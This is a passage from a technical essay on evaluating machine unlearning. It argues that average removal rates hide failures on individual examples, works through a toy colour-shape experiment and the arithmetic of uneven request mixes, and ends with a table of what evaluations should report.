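With a small enough dataset, researchers can test a request to remove each training example on its own instead of choosing a forget set. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a toy model that generates pairs of a colour and a shape. The training data contained every possible pair once, and the researchers requested the removal of each pair in turn.

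The experiment used 256 pairs and 1,020 samples from each unlearned model, so each retained pair should appear about four times. A test flags a pair as deleted if it is missing or too rare among the samples. A deletion request counts as covered if the test flags the requested pair at least 90% of the time after that request and no more than 5% of the time after any other request.

| 256 possible requests | Average detection of the requested deletion | Requests covered |
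|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | 100% | 16.5% |
| NPO with retained data | 100% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 12.1% | 0% |

Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and NPO fail because they also suppress pairs that should stay, especially neighbours, which share the target's colour or shape. All three methods still look perfect by average detection. Neighbours made up only 11.8% of the other pairs but caused more than three-quarters of the false alarms in the two methods that Luo and colleagues examined.

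The criterion is very strict because a single bad result among 255 other requests disqualifies a pair. More training also helped, and five of the 28 configurations covered all 256 requests after 800 updates. The choice of test matters too, because even a perfect removal can get a failing worst-case score. When Luo and colleagues drew 8,192 samples instead of 1,020, one decision rule raised so many false alarms that it covered no requests, even for retrained models.

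### When an average is the right figure

If removal requests are a random sample of the training data, the average removal rate is enough to estimate total risk. A company that expects 10,000 such requests and removes 95.1% of examples should expect about 490 failures. Averages can also be enough to choose between methods. Hayes and colleagues found that methods ranked in roughly the same order under the population attack as under the per-example attack, although the population attack understated the leakage from each.

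Nor can a single worst-case result replace the average, because the hardest forget set depends on the method. The set from *Challenging Forgets* is very hard for SalUn but trivial for fine-tuning the last layers. NegGrad+ leaked slightly more when the forget set held only vulnerable images, while gradient ascent leaked far more with the mixed set. A forget set chosen to be hard for one method can make other methods look better than they are.

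Another objection is the amount of computation these tests require. Hayes and colleagues' language-model test involved 2,400 combinations of models and was feasible only because the fine-tuning dataset was tiny. Naderloui and colleagues reduced the computation by reusing models. They estimate that testing 1,200 images takes about 36 times as much computation as training one model, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA. That is still too much for a large language model trained from scratch.

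But Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Naderloui and colleagues cite as a common reason for removal requests, gives each person the right to have their own data erased. A person whose record remains in the model does not benefit from the 95.1% of removals that worked. For this reason, Wei and colleagues argue that evaluations should protect everyone's right equally.

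Requests are also unlikely to be random. This is an inference from who has a reason to ask, not a finding from records of requests. People may be more likely to ask when a model recites something about them, which means it has memorized that text. Publishers are likely to ask about popular works, which occur many times in the data. If q_g is the share of requests that falls in group g and r_g is the success rate for that group, then

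$$\text{expected success}=\sum_g q_g\,r_g$$

In the opening example, the expected success rate is 95.1% when hard examples make up 5% of requests, 86.4% when they make up 20%, and 69% when they make up half. Readers can calculate this for any mix of requests if they know the separate success rates for hard examples and for the rest, but not from the average alone.

### What to report

No single source proposes a complete standard. The table combines existing practice with inferences from the evidence on what makes examples hard to remove.

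| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
| How the researchers chose the forget set, with results for a random set and at least one deliberately hard set | Wei and colleagues; Naderloui and colleagues |
| Results by level of memorization | Zhao and colleagues |
| Results by number of copies, similarity to retained data, and training stage | Inference from Krishnan and colleagues, Dolgova and Stich, and Yu and colleagues |
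| The spread over individual examples, including the worst 5% and 1% | Hayes and colleagues for the spread; the percentiles are an inference |
| The retrained model and the untouched model, for every group | Zhao and colleagues for memorization; the other groups are an inference |
| Accuracy on the retained examples most at risk | Dolgova and Stich for close neighbours; Naderloui and colleagues for vulnerable examples |
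| Variation between runs | Hayes and colleagues |

Researchers should choose the groups before drawing the forget set, because splitting a random set afterwards leaves too few hard examples to measure. If the true success rate is 40%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way with ten hard examples and about 7 points with 200. Combining all four factors, with three levels each, would create 81 groups, so most studies will have to report one factor at a time. Copies of the same text should count as one unit.

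The worst percentiles need care because some examples land there by chance. Suppose all 1,000 examples have the same 90% chance of successful removal, and researchers test each one in 20 runs. For about 11 examples, removal will succeed in 70% of runs or fewer just by chance. To avoid mistaking these for hard examples, researchers can use one set of runs to find the worst examples and a fresh set to measure them.

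Results for a single example also vary between runs. Hayes and colleagues tested one image on 100 models that had unlearned it and differed only in the order of their training batches. The attack usually classified the image as training data with high confidence, but for ten models it classified the image as not in the training data. One successful removal therefore doesn't show that a method reliably removes an example. Averaging over runs can also hide a run that ruins the model. In *Challenging Forgets*, SCRUB's accuracy on the data it should have kept averaged 88% over ten random trials, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so this probably happened in at least one trial.

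The retrained baseline is the hardest to provide for large models, and results from retraining only a fine-tuning stage may not carry over to pretrained knowledge. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) presents a test that checks a whole subset for statistical traces of training without needing a retrained model. The test can't identify which examples in the subset remain, but researchers could run it separately on the easy and hard groups. Including the untouched model requires no extra training, because every unlearning experiment starts from it.
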